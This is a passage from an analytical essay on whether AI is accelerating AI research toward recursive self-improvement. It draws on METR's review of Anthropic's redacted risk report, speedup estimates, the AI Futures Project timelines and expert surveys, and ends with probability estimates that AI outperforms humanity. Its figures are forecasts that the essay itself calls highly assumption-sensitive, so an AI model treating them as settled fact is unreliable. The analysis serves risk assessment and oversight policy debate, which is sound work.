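Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that it also includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks.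 These are the two findings that matter most for self-improvement.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2, which is the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the company's safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speedup above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already passed its early warning threshold.

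### Does a doubling mean that progress will keep accelerating?

Cotra argues that if METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which didn't accelerate, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. In her simple model, research work then has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so her rough guess is ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate about 12 times, although people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

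But a single burst of progress can happen even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and automation suddenly multiplies total research effort by ten. If a doubling of efficiency used to take five months, the next one takes about two weeks. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. After about 13 months, software is about 200 times as efficient, and the pace is back to one doubling every five months. An observer who measured progress only during the first few months could not tell whether an explosion had begun.

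The example is extreme because it ignores experiments and training time. Davidson expects full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated after that. Measuring r will require several more years of data, or at least several more generations of models.

AI may also have taken over only the easier part of the work of building a leading model, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides into engineering and research. Wiblin warned in July that coding is a shrinking part of what people at AI companies do, and that AI could lag by many years on the messier parts. Li and colleagues' finding that AI models mostly recombine known techniques supports this doubt. The doubt applies to today's systems but not to economically general AI, which by definition can do the whole job.

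### Kaplan on algorithmic progress

The software loop matters most if AI becomes more capable through better software, not just larger computers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power its training takes.

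"Most" may leave out the models that matter most here. Another commenter, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the statement could be true even if Anthropic used more than 10²⁶ operations for its strongest models.

Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a company may need to run an enormous number of experiments to discover a method that lets the final training run use little computing power. Software could then be responsible for most of the progress while a shortage of chips still limited how fast AI researchers could improve the software.

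### How long the interval might be

AI researchers have mostly expected a gap of years or decades between human-level AI and something far better. In the 2022 round of Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents imagined that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then estimated how soon machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30.

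In the 2023 survey, just over half of respondents gave at least a roughly even chance that the argument for the feedback loop is correct, and so that the loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much shorter interval. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress through several milestones, including an Automated Coder, which can fully automate coding at an AI company, and ASI, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The ASI bar compares AI with individuals, so it is lower than Genewein and colleagues' bar of beating tens of thousands of experts working together.

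With Eli Lifland's parameter values, the model's median time from Automated Coder to ASI was five years. Lifland's overall estimate, which also accounted for factors outside the model, was two years, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was one and a half. All three intervals start well before economically general AI, since coding is only one occupation.

Their group has changed its forecasts a lot in the past year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive until after 2070.

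Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their newest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's assessment. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Davidson's model, one of the simple ones they consulted, predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating.

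These dates depend heavily on one estimate. The group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's numbers imply. The model's forecast may have been too low, or METR's estimate may be too high. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The model is also very sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one parameter, which controls whether the length of tasks AI can do grows ever faster, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. An interval of one or two years is reasonable to take seriously, but not to plan on.

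The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but some people in charge of the work want to be able to. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common capability limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Chalmers's conditions allow for an agreement like that.

### Why this is a forecast and not an implication

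Suppose a government lets AI do every job except AI research. The AI could still do that job, so it would be economically general, but it would never build a successor. Whether self-improvement happens depends on what people allow, how many chips they have and how large r is, none of which follows from the definition of economically general AI.

Self-improvement also fixes some shortcomings better than others. If economically general AI falls short of humanity because each copy is expensive, more efficient software would directly reduce that cost. If the copies share a blind spot, they may pass it on to the successors they design. Successors would also still have to wait for the results of drug trials.

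The feedback loop could begin before AI can do all paid work, because a Superhuman AI Researcher might exist while AI still can't repair a roof or run a kindergarten. By the time AI could do the last few jobs, it might have outperformed humanity for years. However, respondents to the 2023 survey expected jobs in computing and mathematics to be among the last that AI takes over. If they are right, the loop would start late.

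The five premises earlier gave a 61% chance that economically general AI outperforms humanity as soon as it arrives. If self-improvement has an even chance of closing the gap within five years in the other 39% of cases, the chance that AI outperforms humanity within five years of becoming economically general rises to about 80% (61% + 19.5%). With a 50% chance of economically general AI by 2032, the chance of AI that outperforms humanity is about 30% by 2032 and at least 40% by 2037.
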